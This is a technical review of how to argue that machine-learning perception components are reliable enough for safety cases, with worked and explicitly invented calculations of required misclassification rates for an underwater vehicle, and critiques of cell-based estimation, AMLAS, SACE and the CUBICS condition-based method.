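The group wrote its template in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, a record or another document that supports a claim. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. A small made-up case for an underwater vehicle's battery could look like this:

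- **Claim:** The battery lasts for a two-hour mission.
- **Argument:** Running time equals the battery's capacity divided by the power the vehicle draws, and 300 watt-hours divided by 120 watts is 2.5 hours.
- **Sub-claim:** The battery holds at least 300 watt-hours in cold water. The evidence is a discharge test at 4 °C.
- **Sub-claim:** The vehicle draws at most 120 watts on average. The evidence is the power logs of ten earlier missions.
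- **Side-claim:** The currents on those missions were as strong as the ones expected on the new mission. The evidence is a set of current-meter records.

A side-claim is an assumption that the argument depends on. The discharge test and the power logs could both be faultless, but the battery might still run out if the earlier missions were in still water. Writing the assumption down as a claim shows that it needs its own evidence. An author can also leave a claim undeveloped, with no argument or evidence beneath it yet.

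Most CAE arguments follow one of five patterns. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one. Calculation derives a number, as in the battery example. Evidence incorporation links a claim directly to a result or document. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. The underwater study relies heavily on substitution because it must use results from a simulated tank to support claims about real water. The main alternative to CAE, Goal Structuring Notation, has similar parts but calls them goals, strategies and solutions.

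### From a hazard to a basic event

The claim "the vehicle is acceptably safe" is too vague to test. In the 2021 workshop slides, Zhao defines "acceptably safe" as meeting all the safety requirements, which engineers derive from hazard analysis and check against general principles of regulation. One principle, ALARP, requires operators to keep a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Another, GALE ("globally at least equivalent"), requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the systems it would replace.

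The group used three established methods in sequence to derive a figure for the classifier from those requirements. The first, HAZOP ("hazard and operability study"), was developed by chemical engineers in the 1960s. A team goes through a design one part at a time and applies a fixed list of guide words to each, such as "no", "more", "late" or "wrong". For each deviation that could occur, the team records causes, consequences and safeguards. The guide words help because people otherwise tend to think only of failures they have already seen.

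In the underwater case, misclassification can cause one of the deviations, a wrong value from object detection. The table shows how part of a worksheet for the detector's output might look. Only the link between misclassification and a loss of safe distance comes from the group's analysis, and the other entries are illustrations.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence | Possible safeguard |
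|---|---|---|---|
| No value | The detector misses a pipe | The pipe goes uninspected | Compare detections with the inspection plan |
| Wrong value | Misclassification | The vehicle comes too close to the pipe | Measure the distance by sonar |
| Late value | The onboard computer is overloaded | The vehicle turns too late | Slow down until the next detection arrives |

A worksheet of this kind lists a cause and a consequence but not the events between them. Hazard scenarios add those events, which helps show where a safeguard could break the chain. For example, the detector labels a pipe as a floating ball, the planner allows the distance suitable for a ball, the next way-point lies too close to the pipe, and the sonar check fails to stop the vehicle.

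A fault tree then combines the chains. The top event is the one to avoid, here the loss of safe distance. The basic events are at the bottom, and Zhao's examples include misclassifications, wrong bounding boxes and hardware failures. Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, so an analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. The event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, and adding their probabilities gives an upper limit on its probability.

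The analyst may have to repeat this chain more than once. A safeguard found by HAZOP can create a new requirement, which then needs its own hazard analysis. For instance, a sonar check adds the requirement that the sonar work near the seabed. Many combinations of basic-event probabilities can also keep the fault tree's top event within its limit, so Zhao proposes repeated "what if" calculations to find the most practical one.

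### An invented calculation of the required pmi

The group's published text gives no figure for the required pmi. The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation would work. Assume that the owner of a pipeline will accept at most 0.001 losses of safe distance per mission, that the vehicle passes ten objects on each mission, and that a backup prevents the loss after a misclassification except in 5% of cases. The probability of at least one loss is then at most

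10 × pmi × 0.05.

Setting this equal to 0.001 gives

pmi = 0.001 / (10 × 0.05) = 0.002.

The classifier may therefore mislabel about one object in 500. Here pmi means errors per first appearance of an object, not per camera frame.

In this result, misclassification gets the entire allowance of 0.001. Wrong bounding boxes, late detections, tracking failures and hardware faults can also bring the vehicle too close, so they need a share of the allowance. The next table shows the required pmi if misclassification gets the whole allowance or a fifth of it.

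| How often the backup fails when needed | Required pmi, whole allowance | Required pmi, one fifth of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 5% | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| 20% | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| No backup | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

An engineer can use such a table to decide where to spend effort. Reducing the backup's failure rate from 5% to 1% allows the classifier's error rate to be five times higher, and may take less effort than training a classifier that makes a fifth as many errors.

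The calculation also treats every wrong label as dangerous. Confusing an oil barrel with a gas tank may make no difference if the vehicle keeps the same distance from both. Labelling a pipe as the docking cage could be much worse, because the cage is the only object the vehicle is supposed to enter. If only a quarter of wrong labels could bring the vehicle too close, the pmi limit would rise from 0.002 to 0.008. Alternatively, the assessor could keep the limit at 0.002 and count only dangerous errors.

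### The independence the calculation needs

The calculation works even if errors on different objects are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. But it assumes the backup fails no more often after a misclassification than in general, so multiplying pmi by 0.05 is wrong if the conditions that cause misclassifications also disable the backup.

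Murky water could make both the classifier and the backup fail more often. For example, if one mission in ten takes place in murky water, and the classifier mislabels 1.1% of objects there and 0.1% in clear water, its pmi is 0.002 as required. If the backup fails 41% of the time in murky water and 1% in clear water, it fails 5% of the time on average. Each component then meets its target, but the probability of a loss is about 0.0045 per mission, 4.5 times the limit. Nearly all the losses happen in murky water.

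The simulated vehicle could use its depth map or its sonar as a backup for the detector. The depth map does not depend on the detector, but it comes from the same stereo camera, so poor visibility could spoil both. The sonar would be a better backup, since sound travels well through cloudy water.

Independence also makes the fault tree attractive. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that losses occur on fewer than one mission in a thousand, the group would need about 3,000 missions without a loss. To show that pmi is below 0.002, it would need about 1,500 first appearances without an error, or 150 missions if the appearances are independent. The number of missions falls by a factor of 20 because the backup catches 19 misclassifications in 20.

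Showing that the backup fails less than 5% of the time takes only 59 successful trials, but each must follow a classifier mistake. With one mistake in 500 objects, the vehicle would have to pass about 29,500 objects, or fly 2,950 missions, to collect these trials, which is almost as many missions as the direct test needs. Engineers can shorten the work by deliberately feeding false labels to the planner, but they would then be testing the backup in conditions they chose rather than those that cause real misclassifications. The tree saves testing only to the extent that engineers can justify independence on other grounds, such as the physical difference between a camera and a sonar.

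### From the estimate back up to the vehicle

Once the required pmi is set, the argument goes back up from the classifier to the vehicle. The lowest claim is that the classifier's pmi is below the required value, with a stated level of confidence. This supports the claim that the detector names objects reliably when they first appear, which is one of the four functions into which the group divides object detection. Claims about all four functions would support a claim about the detector. Together with claims about the planner and the hardware, that would support the claim that the vehicle keeps a safe distance.

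The cell-based method has its own arguments inside the case. The group gives one to each of the four steps, and turns every modelling assumption into a side-claim. For the underwater vehicle, the argument about the operational profile would look roughly like this:

- **Claim:** The weights given to the images reflect how often such images occur on missions.
- **Argument:** A density fitted to a random sample of mission images approaches the true density as the sample grows.
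- **Sub-claim:** The compressed description of each image keeps the features that matter. The evidence is how closely the decoder reproduces images that it has not seen before.
- **Sub-claim:** The fitted density is accurate enough. The evidence is its performance on held-out images and how little it changes when the analyst refits it to resampled data.
- **Side-claim:** The images are a random sample of those the vehicle will meet on missions. The evidence would be mission records that match the collection in routes, objects, water and light.

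The side-claim is the weak point of this argument. The group could supply the technical evidence for the density from its own experiments, but it had no mission records to support the side-claim because its images came from a simulator. More simulated images would improve the fit without making the side-claim more credible.

The arguments for the other steps work in the same way. The division into cells depends on the assumptions about separation distance and shared labels, the error rates depend on the assumption about equally likely inputs, and the final sum depends on the assumption that the estimates are independent. An assessor can challenge each assumption separately, which is an advantage over a report that gives only an estimate and an upper bound.

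However, the diagram does not show how much a doubtful side-claim should lower confidence in the result. The printed 97.5% confidence holds only if every assumption is true. The sampled version has six assumptions, and if an assessor thinks each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%. The bound itself adds another 2.5% of doubt, so the assessor's confidence in it could be as low as 67.5%.

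A small doubt can matter more than the estimate. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that pmi is at most 0.002 but has no idea how high it might be otherwise. In the worst case, the probability that the classifier mislabels the next object is 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.012. This is about six times the required value, and most of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Strengthening a weak side-claim would then help the safety case more than tightening the statistical bound.

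The group left the claims about the detector's three other functions (box placement, timing and tracking) undeveloped. The cell-based method does not transfer to them directly. For example, a box can be slightly wrong, so someone has to decide how large an error the vehicle can tolerate before counting failures.

### The missing human benchmark

The calculation has to start from a tolerable probability for the top event, and the group had none. According to Zhao's slides, this number is outside the scope of an assurance framework, and regulators or industry standards will eventually supply it, but it is "missing now". Zhao adds that the trend elsewhere is to refer to human performance. Developers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers on deaths per mile, and diagnostic software with doctors on success rates.

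For the underwater vehicle, Zhao and colleagues proposed a benchmark based on human divers or remote operators doing similar work, but found no adequate data. Road deaths are rare per mile, but governments count them over enormous distances, and underwater inspection has no comparable record. If remote operators failed to keep a safe distance on one mission in a thousand, researchers would need records of about 10,000 missions to observe ten failures, and even then the standard error would be about a third of the estimated rate.

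The two human benchmarks, divers and remote operators, also measure different things. A diver may have to touch a pipe to inspect it, so "loss of safe distance" hardly applies, and the main risk is to the diver. A remote operator is a fairer comparison for the autonomous vehicle because the operator steers a similar vehicle past the same equipment. The group could have collected a little evidence on remote operators by asking pilots to steer the simulated vehicle along its test routes and counting how often they came too close. The result would have described pilots in a simulator, but it would have given the fault tree a starting number.

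An analyst could also start without a benchmark, by putting the estimated pmi into the tree, calculating how often losses would occur, and letting the pipeline's owner decide whether that rate is acceptable. In the invented example, a pmi of 0.01 would mean a loss of safe distance on about one mission in 200. An owner who knows what a collision costs could judge that figure without knowing how well divers perform. Readers cannot do even this calculation for the underwater study, because it plots pmi without stating its value.

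None of the applications compared its pmi with a required value derived from a hazard analysis. The Siemens problem came closest. Its organisers suggested that one error in a thousand might be enough for safety-related uses, and the group's estimate was 0.0049. However, Siemens offered its figure as a general indication and did not derive it from the hazards of a particular railway. The image benchmarks had no mission and so no hazards. The underwater and ground-robot studies used pmi to compare two versions of a detector. For the clinical model and the docking controller, the group compared its estimates with those from plain random sampling. The clinical model offered the best chance of a human benchmark, since hospitals record both doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes.

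The group considers its safety case complete "vertically", because an unbroken chain of methods leads from the top claim down to the evidence, but not "horizontally", because claims about the detector's other functions remain undeveloped. This is a fair description of the template. Earlier work on classifier reliability often stopped at a reliability figure for the network and left others to connect it with accidents, whereas the template shows which method could make each connection.

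The underwater case connects its methods in an unbroken chain but doesn't give the figures needed to judge whether the classifier is good enough. It states no tolerable probability of losing safe distance, no required pmi and no estimated pmi to compare with the requirement. The failure rates for boxes, timing and tracking are also unknown, so an analyst cannot tell how much of the tolerable failure probability is left for misclassification.

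### Other ways to argue that perception is reliable

Zhao says the template complements similar frameworks and contributes mainly on the quantitative side. The best known of these frameworks is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which guides developers through six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument pattern that developers fill in with their own evidence. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) explains the process using an object detector for autonomous driving, and reports that developers have applied it in healthcare, car-making and aerospace.

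AMLAS and the Liverpool template both derive requirements for the learned component from the hazards of the whole system, but they differ in what counts as meeting those requirements. In AMLAS, a developer argues that the data were suitable, the training was sound and the tests covered the requirements. AMLAS does not require a single failure probability, although a developer could set a maximum pmi as one requirement and offer a cell-based estimate as evidence at the verification stage. This makes AMLAS easier to complete when nobody knows the tolerable accident rate, but a finished case may give the owner no figure to put into a fault tree.

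The two approaches could make up for each other's weaknesses. A good pmi estimate needs representative data and reliable labels, and a developer would have to justify both in the AMLAS stage on data. A required pmi would, in turn, give the verification stage a definite standard.

In *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues start from AMLAS and ask whether a component still meets its safety requirements if its operating environment changes after deployment, for example through frost or dimmer light. Such changes may alter the component's performance, so one average over a fixed operational profile cannot answer the question.

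An assessor with separate error rates for bright and dim light can update pmi for the winter by reweighting them. But reweighting can't show how the detector will behave with frost on the lens if the original data contain no examples of it.

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), guidance from the University of York, covers the whole vehicle instead of its learned components. Version 1.1 begins with the operating context. Developers define what the system can do by itself, describe and validate the domain in which it will operate, and define and validate operating scenarios. They then identify hazardous scenarios, starting with how the system interacts with its environment. None of these first steps sets a failure probability.

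This early work would have helped the underwater case. A density fitted to existing data assigns almost no weight to situations that the data omit. A team that has to list scenarios and justify the list is more likely to notice that its images lack sediment, a visible tether or a second vehicle. The team would still need to find out how often each scenario occurs before it could calculate pmi.

King and Nair (2025), in *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, describe an assurance case for a vehicle that is much larger than the BlueROV2 and was built in a fast-moving defence demonstrator programme. Its engineers used model-based engineering, in which linked computer models replace many separate design documents. The programme decided to build the assurance case on the same models, with a clear structure for the autonomous functions. This way of organising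 a case does not depend on a single failure probability.

It does address a practical weakness of fault trees like the one in the invented example. The required pmi of 0.002 holds only for ten objects per mission and a backup that fails 5% of the time. If another team replaces the sonar or lengthens the route to 20 objects, the requirement changes, and an assessor working from a separate document may not find out. If the safety case refers to the same models as the design, engineers can trace the change to the claims it affects.

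## What did the applications cost in computing, data and expert judgement?

Whenever a team retrains the classifier or changes its mission, someone has to estimate pmi again to keep the safety case up to date. On the published test problems, the computing took between half an hour and two days per classifier, which most engineering teams could manage. Representative data and sound modelling choices were harder to obtain.

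### Computing time

Dong and colleagues report the time per cell, or per norm ball for images. Multiplying this by the number of cells or balls gives the total time.

| Classifier | Seconds per cell or ball | Cells or balls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.04 | 62,500 | 42 minutes |
| DS-1 | 0.03 | 62,500 | 31 minutes |
| DS-2 | 0.04 | 250,000 | 2.8 hours |
| MNIST, each network | 0.43 | 70,000 | 8.4 hours |
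| CIFAR-10, each network | 6.74 | 25,000 | 47 hours |

The group used a computer with an AMD EPYC 7452 server processor and an Nvidia A100 graphics card. The totals are calculated as if this machine processed one cell at a time. The cells can be processed independently, so ten such machines could finish the CIFAR-10 balls in under five hours. Training the auto-encoder adds little computing time, because the one described for the benchmarks has only about 42,000 weights.

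The times for images are doubtful. Zhao and colleagues report the same times, 0.43 and 6.74 seconds, in the workshop paper, where each cell was a region of the latent space and its error rate was averaged over many balls. Such a cell should take much longer than a single ball, so the times in one of the two papers are probably for a different procedure. If 6.74 seconds covers many balls, the true CIFAR-10 total is far below 47 hours. Dong and colleagues give no times for the underwater vehicle, the Jackal or CORONET.

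### What drives the computing time

For the full grid, Dong and colleagues state that the work grows in proportion to

m × (n₁ + n₂),

where m is the number of cells, n₁ the number of random points per cell and n₂ the number of data points behind the density. The second term arises because the density at each cell is a sum of one bump per data point. With 1,000 random points and 2,000 data points, each Siemens cell takes about 3,000 steps and the whole grid about 190 million.

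For the sampled version the work grows in proportion to

k × (n₃ log n₁ + n₂).

Here k is the number of balls, n₃ is the number of inputs in each round of multi-level splitting, and 1/n₁ is the error rate to be estimated. Each round keeps a tenth of the inputs, so estimating an error rate of one in a million takes six rounds. Plain Monte Carlo sampling would need a million random inputs, on average, to find the first error, and about 100 million to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

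The saving is smaller than the formula implies, because each round also moves the inputs at random, and the classifier must label them after every move. The example MNIST command in the workshop paper's code repository, TACPSLab's *ReAsDL*, sets 10,000 inputs and 250 moves. If every input makes all 250 moves, one round takes 2.5 million classifications.

| True error rate in the ball | Splitting, with these settings | Plain sampling, same precision |
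|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 7.5 million classifications | 0.37 million |
| One in a million | 15 million | 185 million |

These figures assume that the moved copies behave like independent draws, which favours splitting. Even so, splitting needs less computing only when errors are rarer than about one in 50,000.

An estimate of pmi seldom needs that precision, because whether a ball's error rate is one in a million or one in a billion makes almost no difference to an average of 0.3. With equal weights, which are right when the seeds come from actual use, the assessor could draw one random input from each ball and count the wrong labels. For 25,000 balls and a pmi of 0.3152, the estimated pmi would have a standard error of 0.003. A computer that classifies 1,000 images per second would finish in 25 seconds. Splitting is worth the extra computation for studying one ball closely, or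 when the required pmi is extremely low.

### Why images rule out a full grid

Each image in the underwater study holds 196,608 values between 0 and 1. At the radius of 0.06, a ball spans 0.12 of each value's range, so covering the range takes nine intervals. A full grid would have 9¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells, a number with about 188,000 digits. In two dimensions, Dong and colleagues use "radius" for the full side of a cell. If the same meaning applies here, the grid would have 17¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells, or about 242,000 digits. A computer that had checked a trillion cells per second since the beginning of the universe would have checked about 4 × 10²⁹ cells, a number with only 30 digits.

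Compressing the images makes the density easier to fit, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reduce the number of cells to evaluate. A grid in the latent space with ten intervals along each of eight dimensions would still have 100 million cells, which would take about 16 months to evaluate at 0.43 seconds each. With sixteen dimensions, there would be 100 million times as many cells.

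### The data each application needed

The sampled version needs labelled seeds, data that represent use, and an auto-encoder trained on similar images.

| Application | Labelled data | Stand-in for inputs in use | Auto-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | Points labelled by Siemens | The same points | None |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 70,000 and 60,000 public images | The same images | 8 and 16 numbers per image |
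| Underwater vehicle | Simulator images with one object each | Simulated missions | 8 numbers per image |
| Jackal | Images of five traffic signs | The same images | Yes, size not stated |
| CORONET | Patient data | The same data | None described |
| Docking controller | None | Starting states in a water tank | None |

Since a balanced training set does not reflect the inputs a classifier receives in use, Dong and colleagues suggest building a separate "operational dataset" from records of similar products, simulation, generated images and expert weighting. They consider this manageable because the data need no labels. In principle, a team could combine a small labelled set with thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings. None of the classifier studies describes doing this, although this is where the method could save the most human work.

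Expert weighting can also make the pmi estimate wrong if the expert misjudges how often each kind of input occurs, and more computing will not reveal the error. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of docking cages and 1% of other objects wrong. If an expert expects cages to make up 10% of the inputs, the estimated pmi is 0.014. If they actually make up 30%, the true pmi is 0.022.

The data also need upkeep. Dong and colleagues propose updating the density from live recordings, using software that detects sudden changes in the inputs. They also propose dividing the input space again if new labelled data shrink the separation distance, after which the assessor has to repeat the cell evaluations.

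### The choices left to judgement

The assessor has to choose the radius, the density's bandwidth (the width of its bumps), the number of latent dimensions and the kind of variation to expect inside a ball. The separation distance limits the radius but does not determine it. On CORONET, the only application where the group varied the radius, pmi rose as the radius increased.

Cross-validation can help choose a bandwidth, but the weights are very sensitive to the choice. Suppose a common image has 100 close neighbours in an eight-dimensional latent space and an unusual image has none, so the common one gets about 100 times the weight. Halving the bandwidth shrinks the neighbourhood's volume by a factor of 2⁸, or 256. The common image would then typically have no close neighbours either, and the two weights would be nearly equal.

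No comparable rule sets the number of latent dimensions. Too few dimensions lose features that affect the label, and too many leave the data too sparse for a reliable density estimate. An assessor could repeat the estimate with four, eight and sixteen dimensions and report the spread of results, but the group published no such comparison.

Dong and colleagues conjecture that noise inside a ball is usually uniform, because inputs that close together should differ only by noise, but they say a safety case must justify this assumption for the application. Justifying it requires someone who knows the camera and the water, and probably measurements of both. For empty cells in the full grid, they suggest paying people to supply labels if the classifier may be very poor in some regions.

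The hazard analysis around the estimate needs a different kind of judgement. Dong and colleagues call doing this analysis poorly, for lack of engineering experience or data, a "dangerous pitfall", but say that any safety case faces this problem.

### Plain operational testing

The obvious alternative is to count the classifier's errors on inputs sampled as they occur in use. About 3,000 independent inputs without an error would support a probability of misclassification per input (pmi) below 0.001 at 95% confidence. At ten seconds per label, one person could check them in a little over eight hours, about as long as the computation took for one MNIST network.

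Such a test can still bound the error rate when a few errors occur. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use the example of a safety monitor that raises two false alarms and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. If the decisions are independent, the standard formula puts the error rate below 0.00018 with 95% confidence.

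Plain testing also relies on assumptions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains that the simplest case assumes that the tests are independent draws from the operational profile, the system stays the same, and the answers are judged correctly. Salako and Muhammad regard independence as approximate at best for successive decisions in a vehicle. They also point out that judging can be hard, because if the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees whether it would otherwise have crashed, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened. They prove that logs which record failures without their type can lead to over-optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

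The cell-based method shares these difficulties, since its seeds and weights also need representative data and correct labels, and it adds assumptions about separation distance, shared labels and variation inside cells. The number of tests needed in classical testing depends on the error rate and the confidence required, just as an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. Dong and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that classical testing would need a large sample because the space of possible images is vast. The figure of 3,000 is the same for two-dimensional points and for photographs.

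### When cell evidence adds something

Thousands of test points around one seed are not thousands of independent trials. If an assessor draws 300 seeds from use and finds no errors in any of their balls, up to 1% of inputs could still lie in balls that the classifier gets entirely wrong, because a sample of 300 would miss such balls about 5% of the time. Testing more points per ball cannot lower this 1% limit. The 70,000 MNIST balls could not have supported a bound below about 0.00004, even if they had all been free of errors.

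When labelled field data are scarce, an assessor can use unlabelled field recordings to correct the weights. This does not require cells either, because the assessor can apply the same weights to ordinary test errors. The cells add information about small disturbances that the labelled images do not contain.

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 500 images from a new underwater camera, which puts its pmi below 0.006 for images of that kind. The engineers have measured how much noisier the sensor becomes as it warms up. They add this noise to ten copies of each image, and the classifier gets 100 of the 5,000 copies wrong. Its error rate with a warm camera is about 2%, which the original test could not have shown.

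If the 500 images had already included warm-camera images in the right proportion, the test result would already reflect the noise, and adding the 2% would count it twice. Zhao now says explicitly that local robustness matters where the operational profile leaves important variation unresolved, but that it "must not be counted again as an independent risk factor" where representative sampling already covers that variation. He adds that a small distance between two inputs does not by itself show that they pose the same task. This weakens the original case for the balls, which relied on closeness to a seed to justify giving an input the seed's label.

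Cell evidence therefore suits a team that has a modest number of trustworthy labels and good measurements of a disturbance missing from its recordings. It cannot help when seeds are wrongly labelled or objects are missing from the data.

### The group's own case for the method

Dong and colleagues describe the method as a way to enlarge the test set, because each labelled image yields many new test cases around it. The operational profile determines how much weight these cases get. They argue that the result is more informative than test accuracy and therefore more trustworthy. They also point out that better tools for estimating density or local error rates can replace the current ones without changes to the rest of the method. They doubt that any other reliability model for learned software is as rigorous with weaker assumptions.

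The claim about flexibility is sound. Plain operational testing makes weaker assumptions, so the claim about assumptions holds only if a rigorous assessment must include evidence from around each test point.

They are frank about the remaining difficulties, which they put as open questions:

- How can an assessor learn the operational profile of images from relatively sparse data?
- How can an assessor find the correct label for inputs that nobody has labelled?
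- What variation occurs naturally within a small region?
- How can an assessor measure rare errors efficiently, and reduce the risk they pose?
- How can an assessor choose a limited number of regions without bias and with a known uncertainty?

They expect these problems to be easier for self-driving cars, which have millions of miles of test records. Those records also make plain testing easier, so the method has less of an advantage over it there.

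### Use by others

The group published its code, so other teams could have tried the method with little effort. No outside research group or company seems to have published an account of doing so. The *ReAsDL* repository contains the synthetic and benchmark examples but no installable package. Companies may have used the method privately, since they do not always publish their safety work.

The nearest independent work, *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024), uses local sampling for a different purpose. It proposes a monitor for aircraft that checks single answers while the classifier is running. The monitor makes 1,000 random alterations to an input and counts how often the answer stays the same. If the count is too low, a person examines the input. Tuning took under four hours per class on a laptop, and the analysis took less than 0.003 seconds per sample. On one network the monitor caught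 99% of deliberately altered frog images and accepted 99% of genuine ones, but only 51% of genuine cat images. Katz and colleagues conclude that the results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards. The monitor needs no operational profile and does not estimate pmi.

The operational profile has remained in use more than the small cells have. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the profile to language models, whose reliability also depends on which tasks people give them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) sorts tasks by difficulty into a few groups and estimates a failure probability for each group from test results. An assessor using this method still has to justify the groups and their weights, but does not have to choose a radius or guess the label of an empty cell.

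## Does dividing operation by named conditions avoid the difficulties?

Dividing operation by named conditions avoids some of the difficulties. An assessor can divide a robot's use into a few situations that people recognise, such as rain at night, instead of thousands of small balls around images. The overall figure is still a sum weighted by use, but each part now holds many different images, and its failure rate comes from counting successes and failures on real objects. The assessor doesn't need a separation distance, an auto-encoder or a vote based on the classifier's own answers. But the result depends on recognising each situation correctly and having enough evidence from the rare ones.

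In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) present a method of this kind, developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. They intend it partly for components in shadow mode, which process real inputs but do not control the vehicle. Someone must still identify the wrong answers, for instance by labelling the recordings afterwards.

### How CUBICS works

The assessor first lists the conditions that could affect the component, each with a few possible values. Rain (yes or no), wind (low or high) and time (day or night) give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. CUBICS assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation.

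For each situation, the assessor keeps a belief about how often the component succeeds. CUBICS expresses it in Subjective Logic, a form of probability that also records how much evidence lies behind an estimate. After r successes and s failures,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The three values add up to 1. The 2 acts like two imaginary observations made before the test, and its effect shrinks as real observations accumulate. The expected success rate is the belief plus *a* times the uncertainty, where *a* is the base rate, the success rate assumed before any evidence, usually 0.5.

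Suppose a detector has found 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn. The belief is 5/24, or 0.208, the uncertainty is 2/24, or 0.083, and the expected success rate is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25. If the detector then misses another person, the uncertainty falls to 0.08 and the expected success rate to 0.24.

The vehicle may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to foggy dawn and 0.2 to clear daylight, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the first and 0.2 to the second. The expected success rate in foggy dawn then falls to 0.242, instead of the 0.24 that a full failure would give.

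CUBICS also updates beliefs about how often each condition occurs. It multiplies these frequencies to get the share of each situation, then weights the success rates by those shares. The multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent, and weather and time of day are not. In BDD100K, a large collection of road images, annotators tagged 1,239 of the 10,000 validation images as overcast and 3,929 as night. Multiplying the two shares predicts 487 images with both tags. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) reports only 18. The number is probably so low because clouds are hard to see in the dark. An assessor should therefore count combinations directly where the data allow it.

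### The test on road images

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with a known failure rate in each of eight situations. The estimates converged on the true rates and stayed less certain in the rare situations. The program always received the true situation, so the simulation did not test how the estimates are updated when the situation is uncertain.

They then trained YOLOv12-Large, a recent object detector, on BDD100K. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) built this dataset from 100,000 dashboard videos and labelled one frame from each for object detection, which avoids the near-identical consecutive frames that complicated the underwater study. Herd and colleagues sorted the test images by weather and time of day and measured the detector's recall, the share of labelled people it found. Each labelled person is therefore one demand, and each missed person is a failure, but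 false alarms do not count as failures.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.6532 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.6501 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.5809 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 |

The main argument for the method is that the pooled figure hides weaker results on rainy nights and in fog at dawn or dusk. The rainy-night result is based on 375 people and is reasonably solid. The fog result is much weaker than its uncertainty of 0.083 suggests, because the 22 people probably appear in very few images. Becker and colleagues found only one validation image tagged as foggy at dawn or dusk, and 13 foggy images in all. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) had already excluded those 13 as too few to be representative.

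If all 22 people stood in one image and their detection errors had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide only about as much information as four independent people. The uncertainty would then be 0.32. One distant crowd could explain the whole result even if fog had no effect.

The size of the test set is also unclear. Herd and colleagues call it the standard validation set, but their counts total 24,650 people. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) lists 13,262 pedestrians in that set. Even a set of 20,000 images with the same mix of conditions would contain only about two foggy images from dawn or dusk.

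### What the combined figure adds

When Herd and colleagues combined the situations into one overall estimate, the expected recall was again 0.6532, but the uncertainty was about 21 times that of the pooled estimate. They conclude that pooling gives false precision.

The recalls match because of how they are calculated. If each situation's weight is its share of the people in the test, the weighted average of the recalls is the number of people found divided by the total number of people, which is the overall recall. The test therefore did not show what happens when the mix of conditions in use differs from the mix in the data.

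Much of the extra uncertainty also comes from the way the average is calculated. A situation with n of the N people has a weight of n/N and an uncertainty of about 2/n, so it contributes about 2/N to the average, whatever its size. With k situations, the average uncertainty is therefore about k times the pooled value, even if recall is the same in all of them. Five kinds of weather and three times of day make 15 situations, which raises the uncertainty about 15-fold. Sorting the images by day of the week would raise it about sevenfold, even though the evidence about the detector would be the same.

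The wider estimate does not account for a change in conditions either. An uncertainty of 0.00174 corresponds to about 1,150 observed people and a 95% range for recall of about 0.626 to 0.681. If half the people appeared in clear daylight and half on rainy nights, recall would be 0.616, below that range. The assessor has to recalculate the average with the new shares, which is easy to do from the separate figures.

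### Priors and misread conditions

The base rate hardly matters where there is plenty of evidence. When Herd and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, expected recall rose from 0.6499 to 0.6503 in clear daylight, and from 0.217 to 0.283 in foggy dawn, where there was less evidence. The shift of roughly 3% they report for foggy dawn is the distance from the middle value, and the full change is 6.7 percentage points.

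An extreme case shows why CUBICS uses a prior. The test data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Plain recall is therefore 0, while CUBICS gives an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. The 0.33 comes entirely from the prior, so the high uncertainty is the useful result.

Misread conditions are a more serious problem. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-daylight evidence into foggy dawn or snowy night, as a faulty weather classifier might. They report that the estimates became more optimistic, that uncertainty increased, and that the ranking of situations by risk did not change. Their own formulas and counts give a different result for foggy dawn:

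| Share of clear-daylight evidence misread as foggy dawn | Expected recall, foggy dawn | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.030 |
| 3% | 0.59 | 0.013 |
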